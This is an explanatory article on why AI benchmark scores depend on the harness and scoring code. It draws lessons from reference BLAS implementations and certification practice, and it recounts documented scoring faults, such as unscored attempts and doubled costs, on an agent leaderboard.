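# What numerical software libraries teach about trustworthy reference implementations for AI evaluations

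## What is a reference implementation, and what would it mean to certify one?

A reference implementation is a program that implements a specification, the written statement of what a program must do, and shows how other programs written to that specification should behave. Numerical programmers have worked with such programs for decades. AI evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it is safe, also run on software, but often no single program counts as the reference. Two programs meant to run the same evaluation can then report different scores.

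The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how the test is run and scored. CTI-RCM, a cybersecurity test, gives a model 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and asks which entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, names the underlying fault. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Gemma-4, a Google model that anyone can download. The scoring code found a catalogue number in only two of the 1,000 outputs, and both numbers were right. The test's convention is to exclude unreadable outputs, which gives a score of 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of what Gemma-4 knows. The model scored 70.9% when the team ran it again under their own common set-up, which formatted prompts and read answers differently.

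### Specification, benchmark, harness, scorer

A benchmark is an evaluation's tasks, data, reference answers and scoring rule. For CTI-RCM, these are the 1,000 descriptions, the right catalogue number for each, and the rule that a matching number counts as correct. The harness is the software that runs the benchmark. It prompts the model, handles failures, calls the scorer and reports results. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, calls the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how".

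The scorer is the part of the harness that decides whether an output counts as correct, safe or successful. It can be a few lines of pattern matching or a language model, which is then called an LLM judge. Automatic grading by an LLM is common, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

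A test suite is a set of inputs with known acceptable results, used to check a program against a specification. It is easy to confuse with a benchmark, which tests the model. A test suite for the harness would check the program that runs the benchmark.

In *Toward Credible IT Testing and Certification*, Wakid, Kuhn and Wallace (1999) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that measuring software, like measuring length, requires a reference, a method and a statement of uncertainty. The reference may be a specification, a program or a body of data with known answers, and each leaves a different kind of doubt. If a specification is vague, two test suites written in good faith can give different verdicts on the same product. Comparing a new program with a reference implementation shows agreement only on the cases tested, and the more errors the reference has, the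 less that agreement shows that the new program is correct.

### From prompt to percentage

Berriche and colleagues write a benchmark score as a chain of functions,

$$S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $P$ turns a question into a prompt, $I$ gets a response from the model $m$, $E$ extracts an answer and scores it, and $A$ combines the results into a percentage. Within the last four functions they count nine settings that somebody has to choose.

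One CTI-RCM question describes a fault in the Linux kernel, up to version 6.7.1, in which a function keeps using memory after the system has freed it. The catalogue number for that kind of fault is CWE-416. The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, which here tells the model to write only the number on its last line. The wording of a template can cause a model to fail. CyberMetric, another benchmark in the audit, ends its prompt with the placeholder "ANSWER: X", and a model called Foundation-Sec returned an empty response to 490 of 500 questions. It scored 1.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. The harness also has to add the chat formatting, the markers placed around user messages in the model's training data. CTI-Bench, which includes CTI-RCM, released code for hosted services but did not specify how to handle a model running on one's own machine.

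The model then writes its response under three more settings. The first is decoding, the rule for picking each next token (a word or piece of a word), which either always takes the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. CyberMetric's paper specifies random draws, but its released code does not set them. One model scored 57.2% with random draws and 17.2% with the most likely token each time. The second setting is the maximum length. SecEval allows five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 refused any request for fewer than 16, so all 2,189 questions came back as error messages. The scorer searched the error text for the letters A to D, found a few that matched the correct answers by chance, and reported 0.3%. With the limit at 16, the score was 81.4%. The third setting is the stop sequence, a string that ends the response when it appears. RedSage-Bench stops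 at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so a line break in its reasoning ended the response early, and it scored 0.0%. With the stop sequence removed and enough room to finish reasoning, it scored 85.9%.

The harness must next extract an answer from the model's text. An extraction rule might look only at the last line, or take the last match anywhere. On a sister task about vulnerability severity, these two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found something. A scoring rule then decides whether the extracted answer counts as correct. This is simple for a catalogue number, but CTI-Bench also includes a task in which models name the group behind an attack. Its evaluator has one verdict that accepts only the right group and another that also gives credit for a related one. Llama-3.3 scored 44.0% under the first and 70.0% under the second.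 The denominator policy, which determines whether unreadable answers count, produced the 100.0% and the 0.2%. Finally, the aggregation step may average a task scored over all questions with a task scored only over those with readable answers, and the final percentage doesn't show this.

A careful reader could not reconstruct most of these settings from the documentation. Eight benchmarks with nine settings each make 72 choices. The documentation did not specify 36 of them, and for another 8, the documentation and released code together did not determine a single behaviour. For example, AthenaBench converts an error measure into a percentage using a constant of 7.7, which appears in a configuration file but not in the paper. When the documentation omits a setting, the released code becomes the specification by default, including any bugs.

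Better documentation would not fully solve the problem either, because some of these choices have no single right answer. Berriche and colleagues name four, including the denominator and partial credit, and describe their harness as a diagnostic tool rather than a universally correct evaluator. Anyone writing a reference implementation for such a benchmark would have to settle these choices by convention and say so.

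These are the audit's worst cases, and they come from one field. Elsewhere the effect can be small. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, re-scored rival models with a re-implemented harness and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about two points, although two coding tests differed by roughly 13. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organise scattered information, the choice of harness changed scores by less than a point on average, while the models' own averages spanned 27.2 points. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on a software-engineering benchmark under a standardised harness and at 55.4% under Claude Code. Well-known harnesses have also disagreed over the exam-style benchmark MMLU, and *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes a single hedging answer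 that three code repositories would score differently. Readers can't tell from a published percentage alone whether the harness contributed half a point or fifty.

### Numerical libraries and the reference BLAS

Users of numerical libraries have long been in a similar position. A numerical library is a collection of routines for mathematics that many programs need, such as solving systems of linear equations, finding the eigenvalues of a matrix (which can give the frequencies at which a bridge vibrates), and evaluating special functions like Bessel functions. An engineer who calls one of these routines usually cannot tell by looking at the numbers it returns whether they are right, because she does not already know the answer.

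Even the obvious check can mislead. Take the equations

$$x + y = 2, \qquad x + 1.0001\,y = 2.0001$$

whose solution is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Suppose a faulty routine returns $x = 2$, $y = 0$. Substituting these values gives 2 and 2, which misses the second right-hand side by only 0.0001. The check looks excellent and both unknowns are off by a whole unit. So the user has to trust the routine, and the question becomes what that trust rests on.

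Part of the answer is a reference. Much linear algebra software is built on the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a set of routines in three levels: operations on vectors, on a matrix and a vector, and on two matrices. A standard from a body called the BLAS Technical Forum serves as the specification, and Netlib, a public repository of mathematical software, distributes a reference implementation in the programming language Fortran. One of its routines computes

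$$C \leftarrow \alpha AB + \beta C$$

for matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$. The reference version does this in plain nested loops that a programmer can read against the definition.

The reference BLAS is also slow. Netlib's *BLAS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* first recommends versions tuned for particular machines, from Intel, AMD, Apple, IBM and others, or the free OpenBLAS, and offers the reference "if all else fails". The developers of LAPACK, a larger library that calls the BLAS, assume that users already have a tuned version and warn that on some machines the reference "may give much worse performance". A tuned version cuts the matrices into blocks that fit a processor's fast memory and may add the same products in a different order. Because computer arithmetic rounds intermediate results, the last digits can then differ. The reference fixes each routine's name,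 inputs and operation, so a program written for one version should run with any other and get the same answer up to rounding.

Some reference implementations are also the version most people use, as CPython is for the Python language. But an implementation can be authoritative without being fast. A laboratory could run a fast evaluation harness across hundreds of machines and check it against a slow, readable reference on a sample of stored outputs.

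Netlib's policy on modified code is also worth copying. Anyone may change the BLAS source, but Netlib asks them to rename the routine, comment the changes and take over its support. Although this is only a request, it keeps one name attached to one behaviour. In evaluation code, one name often covers several behaviours. For example, CyberMetric's documentation gives one prompt and its released evaluator uses another, but a score from either would be called a CyberMetric score.

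### Four things people certify

Certification is a statement by a named body that a specified version of something met stated requirements under stated conditions. The thing being certified varies, and failing to specify it causes much confusion.

An organization can certify code, as the makers of EISPACK, a 1970s eigenvalue package, did with theirs. According to Wakid and colleagues, testing whether code conforms to a specification usually gives a yes-or-no result that holds only for the options, platform and test suite used. They call certification "only a statement about risk", with no guarantee against failure. A certificate for a scorer might state that version 2.1 gave the expected verdict on each of 500 stored outputs, but it would not cover version 2.2.

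An organization can also certify a person, usually based on an exam and a record of practice. This certification covers what the person knows, but not the programs they later write.

For a testing laboratory, the usual term is accreditation, which means formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test or certify. NIST runs an accreditation programme with on-site assessment and proficiency tests. Wakid and colleagues write that accreditation does not guarantee the laboratory's data, and that a laboratory may advertise it only in ways that do not imply certification of the products it tests.

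Finally, a body can certify a published result. In the scheme Wakid and colleagues describe, a government or industry organisation reviews a laboratory's test results to make sure the tests ran properly, then adds the product to a public list. For AI, the equivalent would be to certify that a given score came from stated versions of a model, harness and benchmark. The reviewer would need the run log, which records what the model, tools and harness did.

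A professional society such as the Association for Computing Machinery has members who can review code for safety evaluations, the tests of whether a model will assist with an attack, deceive its users or evade control. It has journals to publish that code in, but running a testing laboratory takes different expertise. A certificate also needs stated requirements. In its call for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", so a society might have to spend its first years writing specifications.

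### Correct code and a good test

Suppose a society had certified the scorer for CTI-RCM. The certified program would correctly report 100.0% for Gemma-4 if the specification excluded unreadable answers, and 0.2% if it counted every question. Gemma-4 reached 70.9% in another set-up. The certificate would be true under either specification, but a buyer who took it as evidence of the model's skill would be misled.

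An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the property its users say it measures. Berriche and colleagues leave construct validity out of their study, noting that a perfectly reproducible benchmark can still lack it, but their audit contains examples of the problem. In four of the eight benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions mainly test recall of facts, which is weak support for a claim about general security skill. In RedSage-Bench, the reference answer for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content is 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. Even a scorer that works perfectly will mark the correct answer wrong.

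The gap can be wider in safety evaluations. A test might put 200 dangerous requests to a model and count the refusals correctly. If no real attacker would phrase requests the way the test does, the refusal rate is exact but of little use for predicting what happens after release. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal this problem, because it lies in the choice of requests.

Zhao and colleagues call the validity of a benchmark and the reliability of the software "orthogonal" challenges. That is right for a broken length limit, but less so where the harness helps define what the test measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the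 record grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells the interface it recommends, but the effect is real. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a later model's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features like those OpenAI recommends.

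Neither harness has a bug. ARC Prize defends the standard one on the grounds that every company's model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. The other harness shows how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it. Both programs could be accurately certified as correct, and a reader still wouldn't know which of the two measurements matters. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores, each labelled with its harness.

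## Why do different programs give different scores on the same AI evaluation?

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, while the leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Stanford's HELM project had written a third implementation. Hugging Face ran all three on the same eight models.

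### Three ways to read an answer

The three programs showed a model nearly the same text, with five worked examples before each question, but they determined its answer in different ways. Berkeley's code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. HELM's code checked whether the text the model would write was the right letter. If a model's most likely next word was "Zygote" and the right letter came second, Berkeley's code marked the answer correct and HELM's marked it wrong.

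EleutherAI's code, as it stood in January 2023, scored each whole option, both letter and text. It chose the option $i$ with the largest

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log p(w_{i,t} \mid \text{prompt}, w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,t-1})$$

where $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,n_i}$ are the tokens of that option. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra tokens pull the sum down. A long correct answer can therefore lose to a short wrong one unless the code divides by length.

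| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

EleutherAI's code scored Falcon-40B higher than LLaMA-65B, while Berkeley's code and HELM scored it much lower. EleutherAI's code also gave some weak models higher scores. Falcon-7B scored 0.350 with it, but close to the 0.25 expected from guessing with Berkeley's code. So adding a constant to one set of scores would not have produced the other. Berkeley's code and HELM use different methods, but their scores agreed to within 2.5 points on all eight models.

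EleutherAI's contributors then changed their harness to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face started re-running the leaderboard. This in effect made Berkeley's code the reference implementation. But Berkeley's method needs token probabilities, and several companies offered their models only through services that did not provide them. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave this as their reason for scoring only the letter a model writes. They re-ran 25 models with standard prompts and published every prompt and output.

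Mai and Liang's scores came within 5.0 points of the ones the developers had reported. All eight models available only through a company's service scored lower than the company had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 downloadable models, 16 scored within two points of the published figure. The companies may have used undisclosed prompts that suited their models, or the standard prompt may have worked poorly for those models. Claude 3, for example, tended to reply in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter.

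### Runs that leave no answer

Evaluation programs still disagree, especially about how to handle failed runs. *Rollout Cards* examined 50 code repositories in April 2026, each at a fixed version, including general evaluation libraries, agent benchmarks and 15 frameworks for training models. All were actively maintained and computed a number a paper might cite. The study looked for seven ways a failed run can disappear, such as averaging only the runs that finished.

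None of the 50 repositories reports by default, next to the score, how many runs failed, crashed or were skipped. One repository handles two tests differently, which makes 51 cases. In 11 of them, the handling of failures could change the headline score itself. Another 31 show no count of the lost runs, and nine log them away from the score. Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, came closest to good practice. It raises an error by default, but users often switch this off, and then failed runs go uncounted. The researchers picked the sample by hand, and reading code can't show how often runs fail.

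They also give an example from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Suppose a model hedges without choosing a letter. OpenAI's simple-evals searches the response for a stated letter, finds none and gives zero. Hugging Face's lighteval uses a different procedure but also marks the response wrong. EleutherAI's harness would probably award the point, because on this test it compares the probabilities of the options instead of reading a written response. The researchers inferred these results from the code.

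The measured effect on GPQA is small. When the same team re-scored stored outputs with different extraction code, the score changed by 1.0 point. The research organisation Epoch AI found that four libraries used different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, at values from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tested one model under varied settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread.

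Tests of agents, which are models that take many steps with tools, leave more choices to whoever writes the evaluation program. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, two scoring rules gave results up to 16.9 points apart for the same stored runs and ranked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. One rule checked the final state of a database, and the other checked the sequence of actions.

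The simplest of these decisions is which runs to count. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60, fails 25, runs out of time on 10 and submits nothing on 5. Three defensible rules give

$$\frac{60}{100} = 60.0\%, \qquad \frac{60}{95} = 63.2\%, \qquad \frac{60}{85} = 70.6\%$$

The 60.0% score counts every task. The benchmark code of aider, a coding assistant, does this and treats a crash as a failure. The 63.2% score leaves out the empty submissions but counts the timeouts as failures. *Rollout Cards* describes the official code of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, as working this way. The 70.6% score leaves out both the empty submissions and the timeouts. AgentBoard, another benchmark, records no score for a task that times out.

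The choice of rule can also change which agent ranks higher. A second agent that solves 62 tasks and fails 38 scores 62.0% under every rule. That is higher than the first agent's score if all tasks count, and lower under either of the other rules.

The way missing submissions are counted may have only a modest effect in practice. Two agent programs, SWE-agent and Agentless, ran GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted nothing on four. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing submissions were counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded, so most of the gap had other causes.

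In a safety evaluation, it can be more cautious not to count a timeout as a failure. If the 100 tasks are steps in a cyberattack, counting a timeout as a failure makes the model look safer, although it might have succeeded with more time.

### Settings that travel with copied code

Some differences come from a hard-to-notice value in reused code. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year and found evaluation problems in at least 18. Many of these problems were in the training data, but some were purely in the scoring.

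One of the benchmark's measures is the number of chemical bonds that the predicted and true molecules do not share:

$$d = |E_1| + |E_2| - 2\,|M|$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the bonds of the two molecules and $M$ is the largest set of bonds they share. Finding $M$ exactly can take too long, so the code attempts an exact answer only below a threshold and otherwise uses an estimate. When Liu and colleagues scored one fixed set of predictions from a system called FRIGID, changing only the threshold from 15 to 100 raised the average distance from 12.56 to 37.99.

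Lower scores are better, and 12.56 would put FRIGID second of the 14 systems on the corrected leaderboard. A score of 37.99 would put it eleventh, behind a baseline that generates molecules at random, if every other system's score stayed the same. This mix-up has already happened with three systems, which an earlier paper scored using the threshold of 100. Their scores had to be recomputed before they could go on the leaderboard.

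The definition of a correct answer also varied. The benchmark compares molecules by a 27-character code whose first 14 characters describe which atoms connect to which. Much of the rest describes how the atoms are arranged in space, which a spectrum often cannot reveal. FRIGID got 9.05% of molecules right when only the first 14 characters had to match, and 4.97% when all 27 did.

The denominator problem also occurred here. Khoo and Barzilay argued that looking up the most similar known spectrum beats machine learning. Their code skipped any test item that had no known spectrum with the same chemical formula, so on one version of the test it scored the lookup method on only 6,571 of 16,042 items. When Liu and colleagues ran an updated version of the method on every item of the official test, recent machine-learning systems beat it easily.

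These metric settings change the rankings on a leaderboard only when they differ between the systems being ranked. Version 1.5 of MassSpecGym therefore includes reference implementations of all the metrics, with the threshold, matching rule and software version fixed.

### Set-ups that change with each release

AI companies also change how they run a benchmark from one model to the next. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, turned reasoning on and averaged 25 for Opus 4.6, and went back to five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI reported results on 477 tasks from o3-mini until it retired the benchmark, usually averaged over four trials. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3,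 apparently on the full set.

The number of trials mostly affects how much random variation is left in the average, but leaving out tasks can shift the score itself. Suppose a model is run on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and solves 334, or 70.0%. On all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI left tasks out of its o3 and o4-mini evaluations because of infrastructure problems, so readers can't tell where in the possible range each model's full score would fall.

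An agent's score can depend on the scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the agent its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI, switching only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The largest recent gap in scores is on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so only with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps a model's reasoning between moves. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to the organisers' figures quoted that month by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

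ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra show that the harness also changes how much other settings matter. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the user chose. With the Provider Adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

### Which causes a reference implementation can remove

The differences described so far come from gaps in the specification, unreported defaults, and deliberate choices. A reference implementation can fix only the first two.

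The 2023 MMLU dispute arose because the dataset gave the right letter for each question but didn't specify how to determine which letter a model had chosen. A reference implementation removes this ambiguity by picking one method. Berkeley's code had been public all along, but the dispute wasn't settled until somebody ran it alongside the other programs. The code later became unusable for models whose makers hide token probabilities. A reference for AI evaluations should therefore need only what nearly every model's interface provides, or else specify a fallback.

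The threshold of 100 and the exclusion of timeouts are unreported defaults. A reference implementation can set these defaults and print the counts behind the percentage. A line reading "60 solved, 25 failed, 10 timed out, 5 empty" would let readers work out all three scores, whichever rule the program used. The same line could show that 23 tasks never ran, although a reference implementation can't ensure that a laboratory's machines run them.

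Scores can also differ because of deliberate choices, without anyone having made a mistake. For example, MLE-bench tests agents on past data-science competitions. *Rollout Cards* reports that the same submissions have a pass rate of 34.2% if beating the median human entrant counts as a pass, and 13.3% if only a gold medal does. Both are sensible definitions of success, and a reference can implement either or both, but readers need a label showing which one each score uses.

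Labels are easily left out when scores are quoted, though. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes its two harnesses, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning the harness in that sentence. The headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also gives the 100% without naming the harness.

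People also disagree about which choices were deliberate. ARC Prize defends its standard harness as the fair one, but OpenAI challenged it in July 2026. According to The Decoder, the point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked newer features. If it had, part of the gap in scores came from an inherited default, and a reference implementation with a written reason for each setting would have shown that before anyone published a score.

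## How do errors in scoring code go unnoticed?

People found most of the disagreements described so far by comparing two scores for the same model. When only one program produces a score, a fault in it can go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the fault is a silent error. A silent error changes the result without stopping the program or triggering a warning, and the wrong score usually looks like any other.

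The best-documented examples come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Princeton University's public ranking of AI agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared harness built partly to eliminate common implementation bugs. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000, and published the logs. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) recomputed some of the results from those logs and found three faults.

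### Attempts that never reached the scorer

HAL's airline test has 50 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with both the Tool-Calling scaffold, written for this benchmark, and its own Generalist scaffold, meant for many benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that being all-purpose makes an agent much worse at a specialised test.

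The gap came from the scoring. τ-bench's scorer compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces, but it runs only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist sends one closing message and exits. Unless it has transferred the customer, the conversation usually doesn't formally end, because the customer doesn't answer that message with the stop marker. In those cases the scorer never ran, and HAL stored a zero, just as it did for a failed attempt.

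The scorer ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts and 51% of the Generalist's. If $g$ is the share of attempts that reach the scorer and $a$ is the accuracy among those, the published accuracy is

$$A_{\text{published}} = g \times a$$

An agent that solved every task but reached the scorer only 51% of the time would therefore get a published score of 51%.

Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions from the unscored attempts in a copy of the airline environment and scored them with the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any model. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed. Across the nine models that HAL ran with both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between them disappeared.

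| Model | Tool-Calling, re-scored | Generalist, published | Generalist, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The two scaffolds tie only on average: the Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and the order changes only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each Generalist score is based on 40 to 82 attempts, and with 41 attempts, chance can easily move a score by eight points. The table is good evidence that the published scores were too low, but weak evidence about which scaffold suits which model.

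Most of the gain also comes from tasks in which the correct solution only looks up information. The benchmark's rule passes any attempt at these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. Accuracy rose less on tasks that require a change to the database, from 0.28 to 0.33. The credit for these is harder to dispute, because each of the 23 newly passed attempts contained the required change.

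### Actions the agent never took

Another fault let Liu tell which attempts had reached the scorer. To determine the correct final state of the database, the scorer resets the data and runs the reference solution in the same simulated environment the agent used. That environment lists every action, whoever performs it, and HAL saved the list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the list with the tool calls in the raw model outputs, and any action without a matching call had to be the scorer's.

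The scorer's actions appeared in 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. This would mislead anyone who used the archive to study how agents behave or to train a new model. Liu replayed the saved action lists for records whose reference solution had at least two actions before any closing step. The outcome matched the recorded score in 70% of these records when the lists were unchanged, and in 92% when the scorer's actions were removed.

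Liu also missed part of the fault at first, because Liu's first rule checked for the scorer's actions only at the end of each record. When the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, HAL's harness adds a closing message after the scorer has run, which leaves the scorer's actions in the middle. The audit Liu posted in September therefore missed 73 scored attempts, and Liu posted a correction in November.

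### Costs counted twice

HAL lists the cost of each run so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. A model call often passes through a wrapper library and then the provider's software. HAL's logging tool recorded a nested entry for each layer, with the same response and token count. The code for the cost column added up all the entries, so it counted these calls more than once. Liu compared this total with the sum of the outermost entries alone. The total was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs, and the two sums agreed in 46.

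One of the runs with a doubled cost used Claude Opus 4.1 with Tool-Calling. HAL listed its cost as $149.98 instead of $74.99, and either figure is believable for fifty airline tasks.

The double counting could change which agents looked more expensive, because it depended on the software route a call took, which varied with the scaffold and the provider. If agent A cost $80 and agent B cost $100, but only A's calls were counted twice, the leaderboard would list A at $160, making it look more expensive than B. HAL's team had removed the duplicate entries from the logs for its own analysis of agent behaviour, but the cost column came from a different part of the code.

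### Why review and repetition missed the faults

Each of these design choices makes sense on its own. Adding up every log entry is a natural way to avoid missing a call, and it is reasonable to score a whole conversation only after it ends. Replaying the reference solution in the agent's own environment is the most faithful way to determine what the database should contain. The faults arose from how the components interacted, often because different people had written them at different times.

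Nearly half of the Generalist's attempts went unscored, but a reviewer who read only its code or only the τ-bench scorer would have missed this. The Generalist finishes its task, sends a closing message and stops. The scorer correctly compares two databases, so a certificate for the scorer alone could have been accurate. To find the problem, somebody had to use the two together and count how many attempts reached the scorer.

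No error appeared because every value was allowed. Zero is a valid score, so a check that all scores lie between 0 and 1 would have passed. A doubled cost is still a positive number. To reveal the unscored attempts, the harness would have needed a separate value for "not scored" or a count of scored attempts next to the accuracy.

Repeating the evaluation didn't expose the error either, because running the same code again usually reproduces the same fault. Before Liu's report, every row on HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, had a tick for "Verified", meaning that the HAL team had reproduced the result. Those rows included o4-mini's scores, at its high reasoning setting, of 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist.

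HAL's unscored attempts lowered the scores. In a cyberattack test, that error would make a model look safer, just as counting timeouts as failures does. Silent errors can also raise scores. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of a method for training models, reports an error that its researchers found when they audited their own scorer. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, keeps its tests inside a function, and the scorer defined that function but never called it, so code got credit for passing tests that never ran. The same scorer had supplied the reward for training some of the models, so their training had rewarded wrong solutions, and the researchers had to drop those models from the study.

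*Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, reports a fault between two components, as in HAL. One part of the harness was written in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict computed by the other, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success.

### Notices beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three faults to HAL on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive. By then the leaderboard had notices, dated 5 October, warning that the costs are too high by varying amounts and that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The notices also tell users to remove the scorer's actions before studying the agent's.

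Five weeks is fast for any project, but on 3 November the archived numbers had not changed and the team had not yet recalculated the costs. Anyone who had already downloaded the logs or copied a score into a paper would not see the notices. HAL had gone further in December 2025, removing all results for a third airline scaffold because the scaffold's worked examples contained tasks from the test.

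The three HAL findings are solid because Liu recomputed the numbers with independently written code and the maintainers confirmed the faults. The re-scored accuracy of 0.43 is a little less certain. When Liu replayed attempts that the original scorer had graded, the replay matched the recorded score for 97% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 84% of the Generalist's. In nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches, the original scorer had passed the attempt and the replay failed it, so 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high.

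It is much less clear how common such faults are elsewhere. Liu worked alone for a few days and examined only two leaderboards, those of HAL and a related benchmark, τ²-bench, where re-grading old results had also gone wrong. Liu expects many more cases because other agent evaluations combine the same kinds of parts. This is plausible, but Liu infers it from how the software works, and that doesn't provide a rate. HAL was also unusually easy to audit because it published its logs. If a leaderboard without public logs had all three faults, outsiders would not be able to find them.

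### What users report

The study of 57 harnesses by Zhao and colleagues covers far more software in far less detail. All the harnesses were open-source projects with recent activity and at least 500 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The researchers collected 19,638 issues, which are public reports where a project's users describe bugs, request features or ask questions. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then classified the rest. After the team excluded reports unrelated to running an evaluation, 16,560 remained.

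Scoring errors, in which the code runs but gives a wrong result, made up 8.3% of these issues, or about 1,370. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%) were all more common. Just over half of the scoring errors arose when the harness assessed answers, with 43.3% in scoring single answers and 11.0% in combining the scores. They were the most common kind of problem at that stage, making up 25.9% of its issues.

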